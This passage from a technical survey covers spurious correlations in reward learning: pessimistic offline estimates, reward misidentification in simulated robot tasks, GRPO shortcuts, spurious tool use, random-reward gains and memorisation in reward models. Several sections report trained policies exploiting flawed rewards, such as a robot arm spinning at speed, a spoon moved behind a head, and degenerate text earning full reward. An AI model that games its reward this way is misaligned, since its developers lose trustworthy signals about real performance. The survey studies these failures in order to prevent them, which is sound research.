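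The overestimate grows slowly with the number of answers, from about 0.8 for 10 answers to 1.9 for 10,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of grades per answer, so reducing it to 0.16 for 1,000 answers takes 400 grades for each one.

Uneven coverage makes the problem worse. Suppose 999 of the answers have 100 grades each and the last has one. The highest score among the 999 is only about 0.32 too high. The last answer's score has a standard error of 1, so that answer ranks first about 37% of the time, even though it received only one of the almost 100,000 grades. When it does rank first, its score is about 1.0 too high on average.

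### Dependence between the estimate and the choice

Jin and colleagues, whose policies learn from a recorded log, use "spurious correlation" for the dependence behind this overestimate. With only one state and one step, their decomposition needs no more than adding and subtracting the same terms. Write μ(a) for an answer's true expected reward and m(a) for its estimate. Let b be the best answer and c the one that the policy chooses. The policy's loss is then

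μ(b) − μ(c) = [m(c) − μ(c)] + [μ(b) − m(b)] + [m(b) − m(c)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the estimate overstates the chosen answer's value, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. The choice of c and the error in m(c) both depend on the same log, so the errors of chosen answers tend to be positive. If the policy had come from unrelated data and the estimates were unbiased, this bracket would average zero.

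The second bracket, called intrinsic uncertainty, is the error in the estimate for the best answer. It averages to zero because b doesn't depend on the log. The third is the optimisation error, which can't be positive if the policy chooses the answer with the highest estimate.

In the example with 1,000 equally good answers, the three bracketed terms average 1.6, 0 and −1.6, so the policy loses nothing. Overestimation causes a loss only when it leads the policy to choose a worse answer. If one answer is better than the rest by 1, and every standard error is still 0.5, the policy chooses it only about 12% of the time.

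The same kind of selection overstates the correlation between the best-fitting feature and the grade. In tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues add up the errors from every step. The problem is usually worse in these tasks because a log is less likely to contain enough visits to every state and action.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Jin and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering each estimate by a margin that reflects how uncertain it is. Suppose Γ(a) is a margin wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The rule chooses the answer c with the highest lower confidence bound, m(a) − Γ(a). It follows that

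μ(c) ≥ m(c) − Γ(c) ≥ m(b) − Γ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2Γ(b).

The first and last steps hold because the estimates lie within their margins, and the middle step holds because c has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(b), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best answer.

If single grades have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and answer a has N(a) grades, a suitable margin for K answers is √(2 ln(2K/δ) / N(a)), where δ is the allowed chance that at least one margin fails. For 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05, this is 4.6/√N(a), so the margin is 0.46 for an answer with 100 grades and 4.6 for an answer with one. With these margins, the answer with one grade in the uneven-coverage example wins less than 0.001% of trials, down from 37%.

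However, pessimism helps only when some estimates are more certain than others. If all the answers have the same number of grades, subtracting the same margin from each leaves the ranking unchanged.

The rule requires good coverage of the best answer but not of the poor ones. In a task with several steps, the log has to cover the states the best policy would reach and the actions it would take. With this coverage, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. The learned policy can also outperform the one that produced the log, because a frequently recorded poor action doesn't affect the guarantee.

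When rewards depend linearly on known features, coverage concerns combinations of features. Jin and colleagues use the margin

Γ(a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where φ lists the answer's features, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the log plus the identity matrix, and β is now a scaling constant. Suppose the two features are "correct" and "long", and the log contains 500 answers that are both and 500 that are neither. The margin for a long, correct answer is 0.045β. For a long, incorrect answer it is 0.71β, and more data of the same kind would hardly reduce that multiple. Pessimism can therefore protect against a population correlation too, provided the model represents the shortcut and the real quality as separate features.

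Pessimistic scoring, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, is difficult with neural reward models because their features change during training. Zhu and colleagues note that a network's confidence intervals are hard to estimate and take a lot of computation, and that the guarantee for pessimistic scores learned from comparisons assumes the scores are bounded. Without a bound, a score can be infinite, and subtracting a finite margin leaves it infinite. In their simulated comparisons, the pessimistic method overfitted as ordinary training did.

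### Good answers that are rare

One objection to pessimism is that it also rejects good answers that are rare. A log might contain an expert's unusual solution with one very high grade and a routine solution with a hundred moderate grades. A pessimistic rule would usually choose the routine solution.

The expert's solution looks the same in the log as a poor answer that was lucky once. Jin and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this difficulty in every case. For any method, there is a task and a log on which its expected loss is at least a fixed multiple of the uncertainty about the best course of action. The guarantee for pessimism matches this lower bound up to constant factors and a factor of β, which grows with the number of features and steps.

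The objection still has some force, because the result concerns the worst case. Developers who know that the rare answers in their log come mostly from experts may do better by using that knowledge. The result also assumes that nobody can collect more data. If new grades are available, it makes sense to have a promising rare answer graded again. Algorithms that collect their own data often do this by adding the uncertainty margin as a bonus, which is Jin and colleagues' penalty with the sign reversed. A developer could use the bonus to decide which answers to grade and the penalty to decide which to deploy.

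### Accurate reward models and failing robots

A reward model can also fail on behaviour that appears in no comparison. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published an early systematic study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

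They recorded runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise, and used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 comparisons to learn a reward, then trained policies on that reward. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the true reward, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
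|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the failing policies had optimised their rewards well. The Reacher arm folded up and spun at high speed. In the training runs, speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the network gave it a small weight. The weight hardly affected accuracy on ordinary runs, but the trained policy reached speeds far outside the range in the training runs, where a small weight produced a large score.

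The Feeding robot learned a different shortcut. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between them decreased along with the actual distance. The learned reward increased as the signed distance decreased, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then removed *distractor features*, inputs such as joint speeds that have no effect on the true reward. This sharply improved performance in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removal didn't help in Feeding, because the network's error came from using the spoon's position in the wrong way, and that position is a legitimate part of the reward.

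Noisier comparisons also led to worse policies, and held-out accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

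Tien and colleagues tried 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons on Itch Scratching, along with larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors, but none of these produced a successful policy. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the spot. The three dataset sizes match the number of possible pairs among 40, 120 and 324 runs. If the comparisons came from pairing every run with every other, even the largest set contained only a few hundred distinct behaviours.

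High accuracy on new pairs suggests that most of the failure came from the shift between the training distribution and the distribution in use. Chance may still have contributed, because a hold-out test can easily miss a tiny weight on speed that does harm only at extreme speeds. Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for leaving the region that the data cover, using a learned model of the difference between new and recorded behaviour, but performance got even worse. The policy exploited errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

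*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a later paper, makes preference labels more informative by adding written explanations, such as "the spoon reached the mouth". It trains the reward model to score runs on features related to the stated reason and to give less weight to other features.

### Unlabelled samples from the target domain

New answers can help even without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) combines labelled pairs from a source domain with unlabelled answers from the target domain, where the reward model will be used. Its method, DIAL, trains a language model with two outputs. One predicts rewards and learns from the labelled pairs. The other, called a critic, learns to identify the domain from the model's internal representations. Training then adjusts these representations to make the domains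 harder to distinguish.

In their theoretical argument, the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The multiple depends on how quickly the reward can change between similar answers.

One experiment used ten labelled pairs and 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same safety dataset. Over three sets of ten pairs, average accuracy was about 84% for a reward model trained on the labels alone and 92% with DIAL, which ranged from 85% to 97% depending on the set. The source and target had the same distribution, so the gain shows that unlabelled data can help when a very small labelled sample would otherwise mislead the model.

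Transfer between domains brought smaller gains. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. In transfer from short argument fragments to full student essays, the correlation between predicted and human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58. A model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

Wu and Choudhury also tested a shortcut directly. Models had to find the odd one out among five foods, four of which came from one category. When fruit was the main category in every labelled example, the rule "pick the food that isn't a fruit" was always correct in training. Models trained only on these labels often did no better than chance on other categories, while DIAL generalised to them without target labels.

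Matching the source and target domains doesn't guarantee that the model matches them correctly. Wu and Choudhury point out that a shortcut can survive if the source task is to pick the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to pick the fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruits with fruits and vegetables with vegetables and still keep the rule "not a fruit", which is right on the source and wrong on the target. They suggest using more varied target data to make this less likely.

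The same method can update the reward model as the policy changes. After each round of policy training, Wu and Choudhury sampled answers from the new policy and used them as the unlabelled target data. On prompts that called for either compliance or refusal, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a held-out set. The method needs no new human labels, but it can't correct a mistaken preference that the original labels don't rule out.

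### Where to spend additional grades

Spreading comparisons evenly would fix the problem in Zhu and colleagues' three-answer example. With about 500 comparisons for each pair, both score gaps would have standard errors of about 0.1, and the third answer would almost never overtake the first. Comparisons must also link all the answers, directly or through others, because the data can't determine score differences between unconnected groups.

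Spreading the grades evenly over many candidates uses most of them on poor answers. The table gives approximate results for three ways of using 4,000 grades in the earlier example, where one of 1,000 answers is better than the rest by 1.

| Use of 4,000 grades | Best answer chosen | Average overestimate of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four grades per answer | 12% | 1.5 |
| Two per answer to choose, two to score | 4% | 0 |
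| Two per answer, then 20 new ones for each of the top 100 | 53% | 0.3 |

*Sample splitting*, in the second row, chooses the answer on one half of the data and scores it on the other. The reported score is unbiased because its errors did not affect the choice, as with a fresh hold-out set. However, the choice is worse because it is based on fewer grades.

Jin and colleagues use splitting for a different purpose in tasks with several steps. They estimate each step from a separate part of the log, so that errors at later steps are independent of the data for earlier ones. In the linear case, this reduces β, and with it the margin, by a factor of about the square root of the number of features. But each step also has less data, which widens its margin by a factor of about the square root of the number of steps. With 100 features and 10 steps, the margin ends up about a third as wide as it would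 be without splitting.

The third row resembles *on-policy relabelling*, in which graders judge answers from the current policy. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the loop used in early work on learning from human feedback. Developers collect comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, refit the reward model, train the policy on the new reward and repeat. An overrated answer becomes common in the policy's output, so graders soon see it again. Suppose an answer with a true disadvantage of 1 wins its first comparison with the best answer but only 5 of the next 20. Its fitted gap would fall from infinity to ln(6/15), about −0.9.

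Relabelling is less effective for underrated answers. A good answer that lost its only comparison has a very low score, so the policy rarely produces it and graders have little chance to correct the mistake. Some random exploration, or a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, leaves some chance of finding such answers again. Relabelling also requires new labels in every round.

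Active preference collection tries to reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing the most informative ones. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original method trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards and proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs. The Bradley-Terry model supports this choice, because one comparison carries information σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) about the reward gap d. This is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and only 0.045 when they differ by 3.

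However, developers know only the estimated gap. If an answer has a huge score from a single win, a rule that selects only pairs with similar estimated scores will never send it back to the graders, even though its score is the least reliable in the set. The rule therefore needs a measure of uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running probabilistic estimate of each answer's quality and uses it to select the next pairs, whereas several widely used preference datasets relied on fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the task as experimental design under a limited labelling budget. It cautions that many of these methods depend on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how well these work for deep reward models.

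Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) apply active learning to spurious correlations in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. Their method combines the model's uncertainty with the transitivity of preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C). They report that it reduces confusion between the intended reward and a correlated feature. Any such method still needs candidates in which the intended reward and the feature differ. If the spoon approached from the front in every available Feeding run, no comparison among those runs would show whether the reward model favoured moving it behind the person's head.

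## Rewarding correct final answers on a fixed set of problems

A learned reward model can score an answer incorrectly, as happened with the failing robots. But if a mathematics problem has a known numerical answer, a program can compare the policy's result with it and make almost no mistakes. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains policies on these grades. The policy can still learn a shortcut, because the program checks only the final answer, and much of the behaviour that led to that answer may have nothing to do with whether it is correct.

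### From a final answer to an update

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out the mathematics of a popular version of RLVR called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and gives a reward r of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
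3. Each answer i receives an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), calculated within the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. A rule called *clipping* limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, their rewards are identical, so there is no difference to learn from.

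Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A correct solution therefore reinforces its valid steps, its redundant remarks and any lucky guess. Take a yes/no feature, such as whether an answer contains computer code, and let fᵢ be 1 if answer i has it and 0 otherwise. The average push towards the feature is roughly

(1/G) · (f₁A₁ + … + f_G A_G) = corr(f, r) · sd(f),

with the correlation and the standard deviation taken within the group. In a group of eight, the correlation of an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so one group is a poor guide. Over many problems these accidents mostly cancel. A feature that accompanies correct answers on one problem after another keeps being reinforced, whether or not it helps to produce them.

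Comparing answers to the same problem keeps features common in answers to easy problems from getting credit just because those problems are easy. But these answers all respond to the same wording, so if searching the web helps on a factual question with a certain heading, comparing them can't show whether the policy should search because of the question or because of the heading.

### A learned checker for school maths

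Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used final answers to label solutions before RLVR became common. They hired people to write 8,500 school maths problems, known as GSM8K, and set aside 7,500 for training. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each one correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

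With the full training set, this system at 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate written solutions. The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues believe that it overfitted to the correct final answers faster than it learned general properties of correct reasoning. If the answer to a problem is 18, the verifier can match the labels on all 100 solutions by checking only whether each one gives 18 as its final answer. If the labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 750,000 solutions in the full set would have an effective sample size of less than 15,000.

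Training the verifier to predict correctness after every token, instead of once at the end, reduced the overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also reduced it.

Some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the labels counted them as correct. In one hand-picked example, the verifier still gave such a solution a low score, so it had learned more than the final-answer rule, but it was probably not checking every step. A small verifier worked well with a large solution-writing model, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Performance also began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, because a larger search found more wrong solutions that it scored highly. RLVR avoids these scoring errors by using a program to compare final answers, but flawed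 reasoning that ends in the right number gets the full reward every time.

### Agents that searched because of a label

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy would tie a useful behaviour to an irrelevant part of the prompt. Their agent, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, on which searching usually helps, and 500 maths problems suited to Python. The researchers added a cue to every question of one type and left the other type unchanged.

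Three cues suggested searching: a label imitating a web-index entry, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, including the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. None of the six indicated whether the question required a tool. Each cue had its own GRPO training run, with eight answers per prompt.

Yang and colleagues measured the shortcut by giving the agent each maths test problem with and without a search cue and comparing how often it searched. The maths training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K was not used in training.

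| Cue on factual training questions | Maths test | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | With cue, after adding necessity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
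| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |

For agents trained without cues, adding one at test time raised the search rate by less than 2 percentage points, so the association came mostly from training. A check of final answers could easily miss it. With the web-index label, the agent's search rate on GSM8K was 40%, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The answer-tag cue reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

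The programming cues had no comparable effect. Agents trained with them on maths problems used Python on factual questions about as often as agents trained without cues. Yang and colleagues link this to what the agents had learned, as accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. If running Python was only weakly related to answering correctly, training would have done little to reinforce it, with or without a cue.

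The researchers then swapped the cues to test whether their meaning mattered. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Search cues on maths problems did not meaningfully increase unnecessary Python use. So the strongest shortcuts required both a tool the agent could use and a cue whose meaning suited that tool.

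The strength of the correlation also mattered. With the answer-tag cue, the increase in searches on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the cued training questions were factual, 12.1 points when 90% were, and 11.7 points when 80% were. The increase was zero at 70% and about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. Each condition had only one run of 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

This correlation exists in the population the questions are drawn from, so adding more questions made in the same way would preserve it. The best of 10,000 irrelevant features would typically match the question type 80% of the time by chance only if the set had about 40 questions or fewer. If the threshold applies more widely, chance correlations are mainly a risk for policies trained on very few problems.

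### Penalising unnecessary tool calls

To fix this, Yang and colleagues added a second reward for the decision to use a tool. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points, so a correct answer with two unnecessary calls received nothing. In every condition they tested, the second reward almost eliminated searching on maths problems, and accuracy was close to or higher than that of agents trained without cues.

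It is less clear why the penalty worked. The cue never appeared on a maths problem during training, so the penalty couldn't directly punish the agent for responding to a misplaced cue. It may have taught the agent to look at the question, or just to search less. The published results for this reward cover only the two maths tests, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The penalty also reintroduces a judge that can make mistakes. GPT-5 Nano also graded the final answers, by comparing them with reference answers, so the experiment only approximates grading by a program.

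### When a shortcut costs little

A planted correlation doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods that use fixed examples instead of new answers from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the chosen answers, DPO learns from preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The researchers applied each method to Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets that covered maths, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. Each dataset had two versions, with the spurious pattern in 10% of the examples in one and 90% in the other.

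Some patterns added an irrelevant feature to the correct answers, such as a date or the word "number". Others narrowed the range of correct answers. For example, the researchers altered maths problems so that every answer lay between 1 and 5, in one case by adding an instruction to divide the result by 20.

Accuracy often fell as the share rose from 10% to 90%, but by very different amounts. The largest drop on document questions came when the chosen response was always "no answer". On maths, DPO and KTO outperformed supervised fine-tuning at both 10% and 90%, and accuracy often stayed the same or rose slightly at 90%. On document questions with added words or dates, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48%, while DPO and KTO scored 30–34%. Accuracy on two of the instruction tasks was so low throughout that it could hardly fall further.

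These results probably depend on what a shortcut makes the model do. A policy that adds the word "number" to every solution can still do the arithmetic correctly, while one that always replies "no answer" can't answer anything. Stable accuracy in the first case doesn't prove that the policy ignored the feature. The web-index label similarly hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. The comparison also lacks a version with no spurious examples, so even the better results may include some loss of accuracy.

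### Higher scores from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can substantially raise benchmark scores, although a policy that learns from whatever correlates with its reward should learn nothing useful from them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with less informative ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems.

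| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect label | Those matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those with a result in a box | 13.8 points |

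Shao and colleagues attributed part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, along with a predicted output because the model couldn't run it. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

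Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so something else must drive the change. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. If clipping limits an increase to 20% of a token's current probability, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. This asymmetry favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, results varied widely between runs and no longer improved reliably. Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation, proving a bound on the effect of clipping and arguing that it provides no meaningful learning signal, although it makes the policy's output less varied.

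Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains mainly to test problems that the model had seen before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It did this for none of the problems in a test released after the model. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in the model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network through which uninformative rewards shift Qwen2.5 from reasoning towards recall.

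The evidence is mixed on how far the effect extends beyond Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards usually gave Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models no gain and sometimes made them worse, and Wu and colleagues also saw little or negative effect on a Llama model. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved Llama models and QwQ, another model from Qwen's developers, and argue that contamination alone can't explain these gains. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help. In an abstract revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues caution that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any genuine improvement in capability.

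Prompts further complicate the measurements. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, rewarding correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average score over six maths tests was 35.7% with the single problem, 35.9% with the 1,209 problems and 36.7% with another set of 7,500.

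The researchers ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied while it trained on the full set, so the choice used information from all 1,209. However, training on almost any of the other problems they tried also raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points. The exceptions were problems on which the model could hardly ever earn a reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

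One of Wang and colleagues' most effective problems was about wind pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually completed every step except the final cube root, for which it gave 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and the reference answer, 12.8, in 6.3%. The exact value is about 12.699, so the reference answer was slightly wrong. Accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 training steps, but scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps.

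Training on one problem mostly brought out abilities the model already had. With both one problem and the full set, some of the gain came from fixing the format of the model's answers. Even without grades, a training term that encouraged varied output raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4%. Results were weaker on other models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average over the six tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with 1,209. The method usually failed outside Qwen when Shao and colleagues tried it on several model families.

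### Why the shortcut account survives

Choosing between habits a model already has requires much less information than learning a new method. "Write the solution in Python" is a simple rule, and a few problems, or even a bias in the training algorithm, can be enough to favour it. The rule is itself close to a shortcut, since solutions with code were more accurate than those without in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but less accurate in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The maths benchmarks in these studies reward whichever habit suits the model. Unlike the test by Yang and colleagues, which moved the cue, they don't separate the habit from correct reasoning.

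Wang and colleagues' experiments also contain direct evidence of overfitting. Late in training, the model answered the sail problem with long passages of meaningless multilingual text mixed with the correct calculation. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, this response earned full reward, just as the clean solution the model wrote earlier had. The model's answers to test problems were still readable and accurate at that point.

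The choice of reference answer also mattered. When the researchers changed it from 12.8 to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the best MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 57.0%. When they used 929725, which the model did not learn to produce, the best score was 64.4%. Rewarding a wrong answer was therefore worse than giving almost no reward, as one would expect if training reinforces whatever leads to the rewarded answer.

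The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that developers train with uninformative rewards as a control and test several model families to check whether a gain came from the grades.

### More problems or more answers to each

Developers can enlarge an RLVR dataset by adding problems or by sampling more answers to the existing ones. Sampling takes only computing time, whereas new problems require reliable reference answers. For GSM8K, people wrote the problems and other people solved them again.

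Sampling more answers per problem makes a rare correct solution easier to find. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 8 answers contains at least one correct answer 34% of the time, and a group of 64 does 96% of the time. Larger groups also reduce chance correlations within a problem. The standard deviation of the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the reward falls from 0.38 with 8 answers to 0.13 with 64.

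Sampling more answers to each problem can't expose a shortcut that works on every problem in the set. Suppose a flawed method gives the right final answer on 70% of problems in the training population. The chance that it works on all N problems in the set is 0.7ᴺ, which is 2.8% for 10 problems and 0.08% for 20. Among 1,000 such methods, about 28 would work on all 10 problems, and on average fewer than one would work on all 20.

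Wang and colleagues' runs can be compared fairly directly because each training step used 1,024 graded answers, regardless of how many problems the set contained. The highest MATH-500 scores were 75.2% with the 1,209 problems and 75.4% with the 7,500, both at step 1,160, and 74.4% with the geometry problem alone, at step 1,940. The larger sets scored about one point higher with 40% fewer graded answers. When the model trained on a single problem, its output degenerated only after more than a million samples.

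Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, gave no benefit when it had few problems to learn from. Each problem came with 100 graded solutions, so the smaller sets also contained fewer solutions, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of problems. The verifier also had to learn to recognise correct reasoning, while Wang and colleagues' policy mostly had to use skills it already had. When developers want to teach something new, varied problems are probably the better choice once each group usually contains both correct and incorrect answers.

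Extra problems remove a population correlation only if some of them are exceptions to it. In Yang and colleagues' training set, more factual questions with the web-index label would have strengthened the link between the label and searching. Adding the label to 214 of the 500 maths problems would have reduced the share of labelled questions that were factual to 70%, the level at which the shortcut disappeared in their test of the answer-tag cue.

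## Reward models trained on human preference data

Most requests to a language model, unlike maths problems, have no final answer that a program can check. For advice, explanations or creative writing, developers rely on reward models trained on human comparisons of responses. Recent experiments on real preference data help to show how much of what a reward model learns is specific to the sample it was trained on.

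### Training with and without a pair

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured *counterfactual memorisation* (CM), which is the change in a model's prediction for an example when that example is in the training set. For a preference pair i, let pᵢ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the person preferred. Then

CM(i) = E[pᵢ | i is in the training set] − E[pᵢ | i is left out],

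where each average runs over many training sets drawn from the same data. Suppose models trained on a pair give the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning, and models trained without it give that answer 40%. The pair's CM is 0.5. If the figure is 90% in both cases, CM is zero, because the other pairs were enough to predict the label. It is also zero if the figure is 30% in both cases, so the researchers examined the two averages separately as well.

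The average of CM over all pairs estimates the gap between performance on the sample and performance on the training population, using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong grades. It does not measure the effect of a shift to the distribution where the model is used, because the left-out pairs come from the same source as the rest.

The researchers used two datasets, PRISM and an English-language portion of Community Alignment. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The Community Alignment portion has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B.

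For each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 subsets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They left out whole users at a time, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from that person's other comparisons. Because only five runs exclude any given pair, the estimate of its CM is rough. If pᵢ varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the runs are independent, the standard error of CM is about 0.1. Patterns across thousands of pairs are therefore more reliable than the value for any one pair.

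Each model was trained for three passes over its data. The extra passes were meant to exaggerate memorisation. Accuracy on users left out of training was highest after one pass, but by the third it had fallen only from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation. Much larger reward models might behave differently.

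### Easy pairs, familiar styles and long answers

Verhoeven and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers on 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, to find out what the memorised pairs had in common. They then trained a small network to predict CM and its two components from these differences and from information about the users and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. The table shows how much several groups of features contributed to its predictions on average.

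| Feature group | Prediction when pair is in training | Prediction when pair is left out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: model that wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM: compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community Alignment: strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
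| Community Alignment: user's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

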